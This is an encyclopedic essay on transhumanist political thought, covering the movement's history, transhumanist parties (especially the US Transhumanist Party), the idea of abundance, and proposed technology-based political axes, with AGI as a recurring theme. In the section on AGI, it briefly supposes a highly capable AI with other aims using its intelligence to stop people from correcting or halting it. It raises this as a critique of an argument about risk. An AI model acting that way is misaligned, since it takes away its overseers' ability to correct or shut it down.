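# Transhumanist political thought on using artificial general intelligence to improve the human condition

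## Transhumanism, artificial general intelligence and the groups involved

Transhumanism is the view that using technology to go beyond present human limits is desirable, and that people should be free to do so. A transhumanist would want not only pacemakers for failing hearts but also a treatment that stopped healthy hearts from ageing, and would want that treatment to be legal. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, set out the wider aims in *Transhumanist Values*: longer healthy lives, an end to disease and needless suffering, and stronger minds and bodies. The work also covers space settlement and superintelligent machines.

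Bostrom had already argued, in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), that this breaks with nearly all political thinking, which accepts that wealth can change hands and customs can change but takes human nature as given. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a history of transhumanist ideas about world order, found that most of the movement's socialists and liberals alike expected more from re-engineering human biology than from designing better institutions. This view is awkward for anyone who wants to found a political party, since parties work through institutions, and it may help explain why transhumanist parties came so late.

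### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work humans can, though definitions vary. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. A system that could do the jobs of both an accountant and a research chemist without being rebuilt would be a good candidate. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term, has long written as a transhumanist about what AGI would mean for humanity.

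A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. No human champion has a realistic chance against the best chess programs, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in medicine, engineering and political persuasion.

The singularity is a supposed point at which machines that improve themselves make change too fast to predict. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) credits the first clear statement of the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. For example, if the first such machine took two years to design a successor that worked twice as fast, the successor would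 need one year for the next design, and the machine after that would need six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... never passes four, so in theory any number of generations fits into four years.

The arithmetic holds only if each round of design is no harder than the last. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the intervals may stop shrinking and change may stay gradual. Transhumanists disagree about this. Bostrom reported that some think a singularity is likely, while others expect no sudden break. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. By 2023, no machine outperformed people across the full range of tasks.

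An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be a clear example. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if it killed no one.

AGI matters to transhumanists mainly because they expect it to speed up the development of every other technology they want. Uploading, the proposed transfer of a human mind to a computer, would require scanning a brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running that network on a powerful computer. Each step is an unsolved research problem, and so is the repair of ageing tissue. Human researchers are few and take decades to train, whereas a working AGI could run in many copies at once. This is why Good wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that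 man need ever make".

Transhumanism does not depend on AGI, as Bostrom noted, because genetic screening, better prosthetics and drugs for memory or mood would also serve its aims. If AGI does speed up research, it would speed up harmful research as well as beneficial research. Bostrom's example was molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical assembly of objects atom by atom, which might abolish most disease but might also produce vast arsenals very quickly. Transhumanists who expect AGI to speed up research therefore also have reason to worry about existential risk.

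Most transhumanist programmes date from when AGI was hypothetical. By December 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Fable 5.2 still falls short on more than half of these projects, so it cannot yet do nearly all human intellectual work, but AGI is no longer a remote possibility.

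### From Huxley's essay to Humanity+

The first modern transhumanists were socialists who hoped to improve humanity mainly through biology. Bell and Taillandier begin their history in Britain after the First World War with the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who both thought humanity could not remake itself under capitalism. They write that over the following decades the movement's centre shifted from Britain to the United States, and its politics from socialism to several kinds of liberalism. From the early Cold War onwards, transhumanists favoured computing and AI as well as genetics.

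Julian Huxley, a British biologist and the first head of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" through his essay *Transhumanism*, first published in 1957. The Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used the word in 1940. Huxley compared humanity to a new managing director of evolution, appointed without being asked and unable to refuse, whose job was to realise human possibilities as fully as possible. He proposed mostly social means: education, more beautiful towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to slow population growth. The essay does not mention thinking machines.

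Huxley's formula, "man remaining man, but transcending himself", is milder than the hopes of many later transhumanists, who would be content for their descendants to become something other than human. He was also a prominent eugenicist, and his demand in the essay for "quality of people, not mere quantity" is one reason critics still suspect transhumanism of reviving eugenics.

Organised transhumanism came a generation later, after the futurist FM-2030 had spent the 1970s urging people to look beyond the political left and right. In 1988 the British-born philosopher Max More started the magazine *Extropy* in California with Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. More also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. He and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its conferences, and especially its email list, brought together people who had pursued life extension, space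 settlement or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) in separate groups.

The Extropians strongly supported the free market. One of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that many people making separate choices can produce an orderly result that nobody planned. Some Extropians would have kept a minimal state for policing and money, but Bell and Taillandier found that most wanted private firms to take over even those functions, along with national defence. More criticised all formal political organisations, including libertarian parties, and described his own creed as "a politics of individual behaviour". He later softened his position, and by 2005 he had replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle that opposes authoritarian control but does not require abolishing the state. The institute closed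 in 2006.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism respectable in universities and partly to bring together transhumanists of all political views. It was loosely organised until 2001, when James Hughes, an American sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, became its secretary and took on the organising work. Under him the association adopted a constitution and built up local groups. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all of its work. It later took the name Humanity+.

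Social democrats and market liberals could both belong because both could sign the founding statement, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). Twenty-two people wrote it, including More and Morrow as well as Bostrom and Pearce. Others have since revised the text, and the Humanity+ board adopted the present version in March 2009. The Declaration has eight articles and opens with the hope of overcoming ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. It also warns that new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value, and lists reducing existential risks among the urgent priorities for heavy funding.

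Libertarians will care most about the eighth article, which favours wide personal choice over enhancement, and social democrats about the sixth, under which policymakers should show solidarity with people everywhere and concern for future generations. The articles do not cover taxes, who should own the new technologies or which decisions belong to the state, so the agreement was real but limited. They do not mention AI by name. The closest they come is the seventh article, which includes "future artificial intellects" among the beings whose well-being counts but does not propose building such minds to benefit the public. That proposal came later, from people who had to fill in what the Declaration left open.

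They have mostly done so from one of two positions. One is libertarian transhumanism, the view that free markets and self-ownership are the best route to enhancement and abundance. Its supporters want the state not to interfere with the people who invent enhancements or the people who use them.

Technoprogressivism, also called democratic transhumanism, is the view that technology frees people when democratic institutions regulate it and share its benefits. In a statement preserved in a hostile blog post, *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), Hughes traced the view's support for a basic income to Condorcet, Thomas Paine and the socialist tradition. He said automation would free people from labour only if they acted collectively.

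Libertarians seem to be a minority of the movement, though outsiders often take them for the whole of it. Hughes surveyed the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007 and reported that those on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In 2007, 16% chose the word "technoprogressive" for themselves. Hughes led one of the camps he was counting, and people who answer such surveys may not be typical members, but a margin that large is still evidence against a mostly libertarian membership.

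The differences between the camps can also be overstated. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) examined mainly American transhumanist writing since the 1960s. Some writers expected change to come from individuals' unlimited freedom to remake themselves, others from the market's capacity to organise knowledge, and others from rationally adding up everyone's long-term interests. She treats all three views as varieties of liberalism.

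### The parties

Organised transhumanism kept away from party politics for its first two decades. Max More distrusted parties on principle, while the World Transhumanist Association wanted, more practically, to attract members of all political views. Its *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2002), a French translation of an earlier version of the Transhumanist Declaration, includes a statement that transhumanism supports no politician, party or programme. The 2009 version omits this statement. The first transhumanist parties appeared in 2012.

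| Country | Party | Founded | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Longevity Party | 2012 (began organising) | Maria Konovalenko, co-founder |
| Russia | Evolution 2045 | 2012 (proposed) | Dmitry Itskov |
| Spain | Alianza Futurista (ALFA) | October 2013 | |
| United States | Transhumanist Party | 7 October 2014 | Zoltan Istvan, founder |
| Britain | Transhumanist Party | January 2015 | Amon Twyman, early leader |
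| Germany | Transhumanist Party | about 2015 | |

The transhumanist groups called parties were very different from one another. Evolution 2045 was a proposed party attached to a billionaire's project to give people android bodies. The Longevity Party, whose cause was longer life, sought a place on the Russian ballot. The British and American parties shared a name but differed politically, and in October 2015 Twyman publicly distanced the British party from Istvan's presidential campaign. Another British participant in these debates is David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists.

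The American party has left the fullest record. Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton*, a blog post from the 2016 presidential race, described Zoltan Istvan as a journalist who had written a science-fiction novel, *The Transhumanist Wager*. According to his account on the party's original website, Istvan founded it on the day he announced it in the *Huffington Post*. It gained its first officers two months later, and they made him its presidential candidate before the end of that year. His twenty-point platform included classifying ageing as a disease and introducing a universal basic income. Because the party began as one man's campaign, its early positions are best read as his.

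After the 2016 election, Istvan stepped down and Gennady Stolyarov II became chairman. Stolyarov had been chief executive of the Nevada Transhumanist Party, which registered with the Nevada authorities on 31 August 2015, according to its *Constitution and Bylaws* (2015). Under him, the national party wrote a constitution and its members began voting electronically on its platform.

Stolyarov still chaired the party in April 2026, when it endorsed a Green candidate in Wisconsin and an independent in Arizona. It had then endorsed five candidates that year, the most in any election cycle, according to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin*. Forty-three members voted on the Wisconsin endorsement.

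## The US Transhumanist Party's claim to offer policy rather than politics

The U.S. Transhumanist Party describes itself as "focused on policy rather than politics as conventionally defined". It favours reforms that help as many people as possible and says it has no interest in scoring points or beating the other side. The wording dates from May 2019 or earlier, since it also appears in Live Forever Club's *US Transhumanist Party*, a directory entry last updated that month.

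The description combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the party serves no faction, and the second is that nearly everyone shares its goals, or would on reflection. The third and boldest is that technology can remove disputes that argument cannot settle, which would let a party stay out of them. The theory behind this third claim comes from the party's chairman, Stolyarov (2019), who in *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance* traced most of society's problems to a scarcity of material resources and time, which he expected new technologies to relieve. If people fight because there is too little to go round, a party could end the conflict by ending the shortage, without opposing anyone.

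### The programme

The party's constitution begins with three core ideals, which members cannot vote to change. The party supports significantly longer lives through science and technology. It wants reason, science and secular values to shape culture and politics. It also supports efforts to reduce and eliminate existential risks to humanity.

The party's members set its platform by electronic vote, and in six votes between January and November 2017 they adopted 82 planks, or individual policy statements. Members rank the options in order of preference. If no option has a majority of first choices, the one with the fewest drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. Suppose 100 members choose among three versions of a plank, which get 45, 35 and 20 first choices. The third version drops out. If 18 of its 20 supporters prefer the second version to the first, the second overtakes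 the first and wins by 53 to 47. The method favors options that many people can accept, which suits a party that wants to hold different camps together.

The platform has grown since. Stolyarov (2024), in *U.S. Transhumanist Party and Nevada Transhumanist Party Positions on 2024 Nevada Ballot*, cited a Section LXXXIV and mentioned proposals for a ninth platform vote. The party's summary of its goals ranges from an unconditional basic income and nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. The summary mentions AI once, as one of sixteen technologies to support.

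The table sets out the planks that bear on AI. The 2017 national wording comes from *A Cult of Technoscience?* (Huber 2020), a University of Vienna master's thesis on the American and German party programmes. The rest comes from the Nevada Transhumanist Party, which shares several planks with the national party word for word. The Nevada text is weaker evidence of what members want, because Stolyarov can amend it on his own and holds his post there for life unless he resigns.

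| Subject | Position | Where the wording appears |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging technologies | Supports AI along with fifteen other named technologies | U.S. Transhumanist Party; Nevada Transhumanist Party |
| Existential risk | Favours precautions and "protective technologies", without naming AI | Nevada Transhumanist Party |
| Voting districts | An automated system such as an AI should redraw boundaries | National programme, in Huber; Nevada Transhumanist Party |
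| Legislation | An AI should assess the risks and harmful effects of laws | National programme, in Huber |
| Status of AI systems | Treats sentient AIs at "Level 5" or above as beings with rights; industry may use lesser ones much as it uses machines | National programme, in Huber |
| Weapons | Opposes weapons that can kill or injure without a human command each time | Nevada Transhumanist Party, added in 2020 |
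| Pandemics | Supports robots that help COVID-19 patients and let factories run with fewer people | Nevada Transhumanist Party, added in 2020 |

The party has little policy specific to AGI. None of these planks covers who should build or own AGI, what tests it should pass or who could stop a dangerous project. The strictest, on weapons, applies to quite simple drones. In its national programme, the party does oppose some "detrimental technologies", but its examples are weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance and a type of airport scanner. Members could support the whole list whether they wanted a public laboratory to build AGI or preferred to leave it to private firms.

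Istvan, the party's founder, had given AI more prominence in his twenty-point platform. He put it first among the existential risks that government should guard against, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear disaster. He predicted that robots would take most jobs within 25 years (30 in another point) and used that prediction to justify his tax and basic-income plans. He also wanted to prepare for the rights of conscious robots.

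The members' platform keeps the basic income and the concern for artificial minds, but it lists AI among the technologies to support instead of among the dangers. Its core ideal on existential risk names no particular technology. The platform also adds proposals to use AI to draw electoral districts and assess laws.

Some other changes reduce the role of the state, at least in Nevada. Istvan called for free public education at every level and compulsory college, whereas the Nevada party looks mainly to private innovation to improve education. He wanted a flat tax until robots made individual taxes unnecessary, but the national and Nevada parties now prefer a sales tax that applies only to purchases from large businesses. Both parties still share Istvan's belief that science and technology "can solve most of the world's problems", which is a simpler form of the theory of abundance.

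### Whether nearly everyone shares the goals

In his conference slides *Overcoming Polarization Through Transhumanism*, Stolyarov (2024) listed goals that he considered to be in the common interest of humanity: radically longer lives, material abundance, greater intelligence, better cooperation and fewer existential risks. He expected conspiracy theorists on the alt-right to oppose transhumanism as the plot of a global elite, and militant egalitarians on the far left to oppose it as "only for the rich". He wanted to counter both views before they hardened, and he warned of the consequences of not correcting misconceptions in time.

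The egalitarians' worry is not obviously a misconception. A treatment that slows ageing could benefit everyone who receives it and still leave the rich living to 150 and the poor to 80. Whether that happened would depend on the treatment's price and who paid for it, which are ordinary political questions.

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas objects more broadly that transhumanists have faith that enhancement will do more good than harm, so an inquiry that found the dangers greater would seem to contradict their ideology. The core ideal on existential risk partly answers this objection, since the party accepts that technology could do enormous harm. But the Nevada party holds that the strongest safeguards come from developing protective technologies, and the plank does not include the view that some things are better left unbuilt.

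Agreement about a goal can also hide disagreement about the means. Nearly everyone wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The Nevada party would pursue one by replacing the Food and Drug Administration, the federal agency that approves medicines, with a Radical Life Extension Administration. Companies could then sell any treatment that had passed affordable safety tests. Patients would get some effective drugs years earlier, but they would also pay for drugs that did nothing and place their hopes in them. Two people who value the cure equally can disagree about whether this trade-off is worth it.

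The claim of shared goals is most plausible where the goals are vaguest. Huber calls "technology" in both party programmes a "plastic word", the linguist Uwe Poerksen's term for a word so general that readers can supply their own meaning. A promise to solve a problem with "innovative technologies" therefore attracts people who would oppose one another once somebody named the technology and its cost.

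### Abortion and artificial wombs

In November 2024 Nevadans voted on Question 6, which proposed adding a right to abortion to the state constitution. The right would apply until the fetus was viable (roughly, able to survive outside the womb), and afterwards if the pregnant person's life or health required an abortion. The national and Nevada Transhumanist Parties declared themselves "intentionally and conscientiously neutral". Stolyarov explained that abortion involves "an inherent conflict of rights, which cannot be resolved using contemporary technology", and accused both major parties of using it to divide the public. He noted that state law already allowed abortion up to 24 weeks, so defeating Question 6 would not change what was legal, and that members could vote as they chose.

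The party's long-term answer to the abortion debate is ectogenesis, the growth of a fetus in an artificial womb. The platform presents it as a way to reconcile a fetus's right to life with a woman's freedom not to carry the fetus, and so make the debate obsolete. Istvan, who personally supports abortion rights, made a similar case in the *New York Times* in 2019. Stolyarov acknowledged that the technology is not yet available for humans.

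An abortion at ten weeks ends both the pregnancy and the life of the fetus. With ectogenesis, if doctors could safely move the fetus to an artificial womb, a woman could end the pregnancy without ending the fetus's life. Some people oppose abortion only because the fetus dies, and some defend it only because nobody should have to stay pregnant. For those people, ectogenesis would remove the conflict, and the party is right to count that as a gain.

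Much of the conflict over abortion would remain. People would still disagree about whether a ten-week fetus has a right to life, and that would affect whether they thought the state could require a woman to have a transfer. The transfer might involve surgery where pills would have been enough. It would not help women who seek an abortion because they do not want to become a parent at all. Somebody would also have to pay for the artificial womb and bring up the child.

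Artificial wombs could also reopen the legal question, because Question 6 would protect abortion until viability. If the technology could sustain a fetus from the first weeks, a court might decide that almost every fetus was viable. That would leave very little of the general right to abortion, unless the law excluded artificial wombs from its definition of viability.

The party's neutrality on abortion also implies a position, because calling abortion a conflict of rights means accepting that the fetus has a right to life, which many supporters of legal abortion deny. Huber criticised the German Transhumanist Party for a similar proposal because it treated even cultural and religious disagreements as things that technology could resolve or avoid. The American party seems to have avoided the disagreement rather than resolved it, since voters in 2024 had to decide before the technology existed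 and the party could only advise them to follow their own judgement.

The plan to let an AI draw voting districts has the same weakness. It would have the benefit of stopping politicians from drawing boundaries to suit themselves, but the software would still need an aim, such as compact districts, close contests or seats in proportion to votes. These aims can produce different maps and winners, so the parties would fight over the instructions instead of the map. Huber found no sign in the programme that its writers had considered whether such a system might be biased.

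### The same test for AGI

AGI would have a much wider effect than an artificial womb if it made most goods and services cheap. Some disputes would then become less serious. For example, governments argue over which patients should get an expensive drug because they cannot afford it for everyone, and they would have less reason to argue if it cost almost nothing. Stolyarov's theory is strongest in cases like this, where shortage is the only problem.

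Other disputes concern things that greater production cannot increase. Only one person or body can have the final say over what an AGI does. David Wood of London Futurists agrees with Stolyarov about the promise of abundance but regards control as a separate danger. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), published on his blog dw2, he wrote that AI could provide more than enough for everyone, but that humanity faces catastrophic risks from the few people who will control systems close to AGI. People would also still disagree about how much danger to accept for an earlier cure, since those who gained most might not bear the most risk.

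The party's approach is harder to apply to AGI than to abortion because of timing. A party can stay neutral on abortion while it waits for artificial wombs, and its neutrality won't make them less useful. But disputes about who should build AGI, and under what rules, arise before AGI exists, and somebody would already control it by the time it could make everyone rich enough not to care how those disputes were settled.

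Stolyarov's own account of polarisation also implies that abundance would do less to reduce it than his theory suggests. Material scarcity is only one of the five causes his slides list. The others are the belief that one side's gain must be another's loss, demagogues, elites who protect their power by dividing the public, and voting systems that produce two dominant parties. Abundance might weaken the belief that gains require losses over time, but demagogues and entrenched elites can flourish in rich countries. For the voting system, he proposes ranked ballots, open primaries and proportional representation, which are institutional changes that need no new technology.

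Stolyarov's view of the danger may help explain why the party has so little AGI policy. In a 2022 essay written in his own name, he argued that AI will never pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons. He wrote that nuclear weapons are "dumb" whereas AI will be "smart", and that people will have many chances to step in before a disaster. This argument is reasonable if the system accepts correction, but it does not cover a very capable system with other aims, which could use the same intelligence to keep people from stopping it.

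### How neutral the party has been

The party has had at least one success that fits its claim to offer policy rather than politics. In 2019 the Nevada legislature considered Assembly Bill 226, which at one stage would have banned both voluntary and forced microchip implants. Transhumanists testified against the ban and held a forum in the legislature building. Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to stop only certain bodies, such as employers and insurers, from requiring implants. Stolyarov (2019), in *Progress in the Politics of Abundance*, credited the campaign for the change and reported only mild disagreement from a few visitors to the forum. Lawmakers may have had other reasons, but the party pursued a specific aim without attacking anyone.

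The party takes sides on larger questions. In 2024 it took a position on four of Nevada's seven ballot questions and was neutral on the other three. It opposed requiring voters to prove their identity, a requirement that Republicans more often support. It strongly supported ranked-choice voting, which the Republican and Democratic parties both opposed and which would help small parties like itself. The Nevada platform calls for an end to income tax, property taxes, private prisons and the Electoral College, and for legal status for undocumented immigrants with no history of violent crime. It also condemns the "America First" movement by name. The national party supports complete nuclear disarmament, "even if unilateral".

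This mixture matches neither major party, which supports the claim of independence. But a voter who thinks unilateral disarmament would invite an attack will see it as conventional politics.

Military spending is a good test, because transhumanism does not require a particular view of it. Istvan wanted a "scientific and educational industrial complex" in place of the military one. The Nevada platform would increase public money for disease research only if the military budget were cut by a larger amount. The sociologist Steve Fuller has praised the party's emphasis on morphological freedom, the right to alter one's own body. But he thinks the party is too critical of the Department of Defense, which he sees as a possible ally on human enhancement and existential risk. A person can accept all three core ideals and still agree with Fuller, so the party's position needs some further political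 belief to support it.

The party's critics on the left think that belief is libertarianism. Benedikter, Siepmann and McIntosh describe Istvan's philosophy as a libertarian basis for transhumanist politics in the title of their chapter *Zoltan Istvan's "Teleological Egocentric Functionalism"*. *Against Hypocrisy*, an essay by a left-wing critic who wants the party to grow, calls both Istvan and Stolyarov libertarians. The party's programme is less libertarian than they suggest, since it includes a basic income and more money for the National Institutes of Health.

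*Against Hypocrisy* mainly criticizes Section XL of the party's platform, which opposes secular doctrines that reject reason, censor people, violate their rights or impose beliefs by force, and names Stalinism and Maoism as examples. The essay argues that naming them breaks the party's promise to welcome people of all political views, because capitalist states have done the same things. It cites the Communist Control Act of 1954, an American law against the Communist Party. It adds that transhumanism owes a debt to the Russian Cosmists, who hoped to abolish death, and that Stalin funded early research on blood transfusion. The essay calls for the party to delete the two names.

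Stalin's funding of medical research does not show that Stalinism respected individual rights, and the essay does not seriously argue that it did. The essay's complaint about selective examples is stronger, because the test in Section XL is general but the members chose whom to name. The Nevada version also lists campus censorship in the name of "social justice", which, unlike opposing Stalin, places the party on one side of a current American argument.

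The most direct evidence against the party's claim came from its presidential nominee, Johannon Ben Zion, who won the 2019 primary against eight other candidates. In June 2020 he left, saying that his technoprogressivism was incompatible with the party. He sought the Reform Party's nomination instead, so ambition may have played a part, and one departure cannot show what other members felt. Still, technoprogressives are one of the main transhumanist camps, so a party for all transhumanists would have to keep them, and the members had just chosen one as their nominee.

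The party replies that it is a "big tent". Stolyarov wrote that it had deliberately avoided any "litmus test" on abortion for its members, and the Nevada rules let members vote for whomever they like. *Against Hypocrisy* lists communists, anarchists, centrists and libertarians among the members. This is a fair answer to the charge that the party excludes people, but it does not make the platform neutral, because members with different views still have to vote on one text and some will be outvoted.

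Amon Twyman of the British party argued in Transpolitica's *Political Transhumanism and the Transhumanist Party* that transhumanist parties should not claim to speak for all transhumanists, since trying to please every group would lead to "deadlock and bland policy". The American party's position on health care supports his argument. Its Transhumanist Bill of Rights endorses universal health care but allows governments, private firms or both to provide it. Libertarians and social democrats can both accept that, but a legislator could not use it to decide whether to vote for public health insurance.

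## A division over technology in place of left and right

The U.S. Transhumanist Party tries to stay out of the dispute between left and right. Other writers have argued that the left-right distinction is outdated, or at least incomplete, because people now divide over technology.

Left and right disagree above all about equality. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio held that the left favours equality and the right inequality, and Hugo Drochon, in *From Dusk till Dawn*, still finds this definition sound. People on the left will usually support a higher tax on large incomes to pay for hospitals, because it narrows the gap between rich and poor. People on the right will more often oppose it, because they think high earners deserve to keep their money or that the tax will discourage work. The two sides also argue about nation, religion and authority, and a person's views on those subjects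 don't always match their views on tax.

Many people have announced the end of the division between left and right before. The political theorist Corey Robin (2015), in *The Bullshit Beyond Ideology*, observed that calls for a "Third Way" go back to the French Revolution, and that fascists often described themselves as neither right nor left. That history is a reason to check whether the old disagreements have gone away or only have new names, though it doesn't prove the latest proposal wrong.

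The proposal has three main versions. FM-2030 wanted to leave left and right behind, Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska expected them to split and recombine, and Dan Zimmer keeps them and adds a second axis.

### FM-2030 and the human predicament

FM-2030, born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, was an Iranian diplomat's son who worked for the United Nations before becoming a novelist and then a futurist. In *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973), he argued that everyone from conservatives to left-wing radicals accepted that people age, die, work for a living and stay on one planet, and disagreed only about how to live well within those limits. Up-Wingers wanted to remove the limits and accepted "no human predicament as permanent". By this standard, even a communist revolution was conservative, because the workers who seized the factories would still grow old and die.

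He also argued that automation, which he called cybernation, would spread abundance "without significant redistribution of wealth". This anticipates Stolyarov's theory of abundance. With robots and fusion power, the left could drop its main demand and the right its main objection. He concluded that politics was no longer the most effective way to change the world. According to Tiven's *The Future Takes Forever*, the manifesto ended by promising that Up-Wingers would not run for office or seek power.

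The rest of the book still contains a good deal of politics. In *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, a review for Reason's libertarian readers, William Danks picked out proposals to abolish marriage, to make having children a collective decision, to replace "my house" and "my land" with "our house" and "our land", and to set up a United Nations council to plan transport and communications. Danks had loved FM-2030's previous book, but he called the economics of this one state socialism plus computers. He had his own politics to defend, but his complaint is fair, because fusion power would not settle whether houses should belong to individuals or to the community.

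FM-2030, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2000 at age 69, also expected the technology far too soon. In a 1981 article, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he forecast that by about 2010 disease would be gone and life expectancy would be indefinite.

He also misjudged a conflict over territory. On 4 September 1972 he wrote in the *New York Times* that the Arab-Israeli dispute was a "monumental bore" in a world that was moving beyond national homelands. The next day the Palestinian group Black September took eleven Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and the conflict has continued since his death.

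### Fuller and Lipinska on risk

Fuller and Lipinska applied the idea to present-day politics in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, Fuller described the left as an uneasy alliance of technocrats, who want to improve society from the top down, and communitarians, who want to build it from the bottom up. He described the right as a similar alliance of libertarians and traditionalists. In what he called a "90-degree revolution", technocrats and libertarians would join forces at the up pole, and communitarians and traditionalists at the down pole. He saw Pope Francis's environmentalism as an early sign of this shift, because it sounded progressive but, in his view, aimed to restore a natural order.

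The two new poles differ in their attitude to risk. Down-wingers follow the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Strong forms of the principle require innovators to show first that a technology is safe. Up-wingers follow Max More's proactionary principle, under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology must consider what would be lost by forgoing it as well as its risks. Fuller adds that proactionary people think about compensation for losses that precautionary people see as irreversible.

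A strict precautionary regulator would keep a new genetically modified crop out of the fields until the developer had shown that it would not harm other plants. A proactionary regulator might allow planting, watch the results and make the company pay for any damage. Fuller favours such crops, since farmers altered species by selective breeding for thousands of years while knowing much less about genes. His approach works reasonably well for a ruined harvest but badly for an existential risk, because nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction.

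Fuller's up pole is also divided, as he partly admits. He said that rich libertarians in Silicon Valley were moving beyond the reach of states, while progressive technocrats still depended on trade unions and groups that claim to speak for the poor. His example was President Obama's rescue of the American car industry. Fuller argued that if the government had let the firms fail, many people would have lost their jobs in the short term, but investors and public bodies would have had more reason to develop electric cars. A libertarian and a technocrat, both in the up pole, might want electric cars and still disagree along left-right lines about what the country owes those workers.

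In a 2012 essay, excerpted in the blog post *Proactionaries vs. Precautionaries* (2021), Fuller predicted that both new poles would reject the classic welfare state. Proactionaries would turn it into a way to back people who take risks. Precautionaries would want to give the whole planet more security than any welfare state could provide even for its own citizens. The American Transhumanist Party's support for universal health care fits this prediction badly.

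### Zimmer's second axis

Dan Zimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a more modest proposal in *A New Political Compass* (2025). He thinks left and right still describe a real disagreement. The left believes people can build far more just and rational societies than today's, while the right accepts some inequality and division as a result of human weakness. Both sides ask what is good for human beings. He adds a second axis for people who have shifted their loyalty from humanity to "Life", by which he means all living things seen as a single process.

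He traces this shift to cybernetics, the study of how complex systems keep going in a universe that tends towards disorder. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. To a cyberneticist, a cell, a forest, a brain and a computer have something in common, since each uses energy and information to hold off decay. People drew two different lessons from this:

- If life is essentially information processing, it can run on silicon as well as in flesh. The aim is then to have more of it, eventually beyond Earth. Zimmer calls this view Up, and says its supporters prize intelligence.
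- If life is essentially a system of parts that depend on one another, the aim is to keep the whole in balance. Zimmer calls this view Down, and says its supporters prize wisdom, including the wisdom to leave things alone.

The environmental crises of the 1960s and 1970s divided the two camps. One concluded that humanity had to respect the planet's limits, and the other treated those limits as engineering problems.

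FM-2030 used "down" for everyone who disagreed with him. Zimmer uses it only for people who hold the second view of life, so a trade unionist who cares mainly about wages has no place on his axis. Zimmer divides the axis into seven steps.

| Step | Goal | Zimmer's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Far Up | Go beyond biology as soon as possible, whatever the human cost | Effective accelerationism; some leading AI researchers |
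| Up | Use technology to overcome biological limits on thought and lifespan | Mainstream transhumanism; Future of Life Institute |
| Center Up | Adopt some technologies and give up others, while managing the Earth more actively | Breakthrough Institute |
| Centrist | Treat the well-being of humans, animals and ecosystems as one | Planetary Health Alliance |
| Center Down | Adopt some technologies and give up others, while disturbing the Earth less | Berggruen Institute |
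| Down | Give up some technologies and economic growth to live in balance with the Earth | Green parties that favour degrowth |
| Far Down | Reduce human power over nature almost to nothing | Dark Mountain Project; Voluntary Human Extinction Movement |

The middle steps overlap considerably, as Zimmer says. Nathan Gardels edits the magazine that published Zimmer's essay. In *The Clash Between Technology & Ecology*, he calls the choice between technology and ecology a "false opposition", because AI can help scientists understand the climate and repair damage to it. He sees the new axis as overlaying the older struggle over equality.

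The top two rows matter most for AGI. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, wants AI developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against a rush to superintelligence, and in 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Zimmer places the two on the same side, one step apart.

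Zimmer's reason for doing so is that the physicist Max Tegmark, whom he calls a prominent transhumanist, co-founded the institute and has speculated about how much of the universe a superintelligence could colonise. Tegmark and the accelerationists have similar ultimate hopes. On Zimmer's scale, people at Far Up are also in more of a hurry and care less about harm to people. But the scale makes caution about AI look like a milder form of the same enthusiasm. If a parliament voted on a ban on superintelligence, the institute would side with many degrowth Greens against the accelerationists. Giving up particular technologies appears on the scale only from Center Up downwards, yet the institute wants to give up, at least for now, the technology that accelerationists want most.

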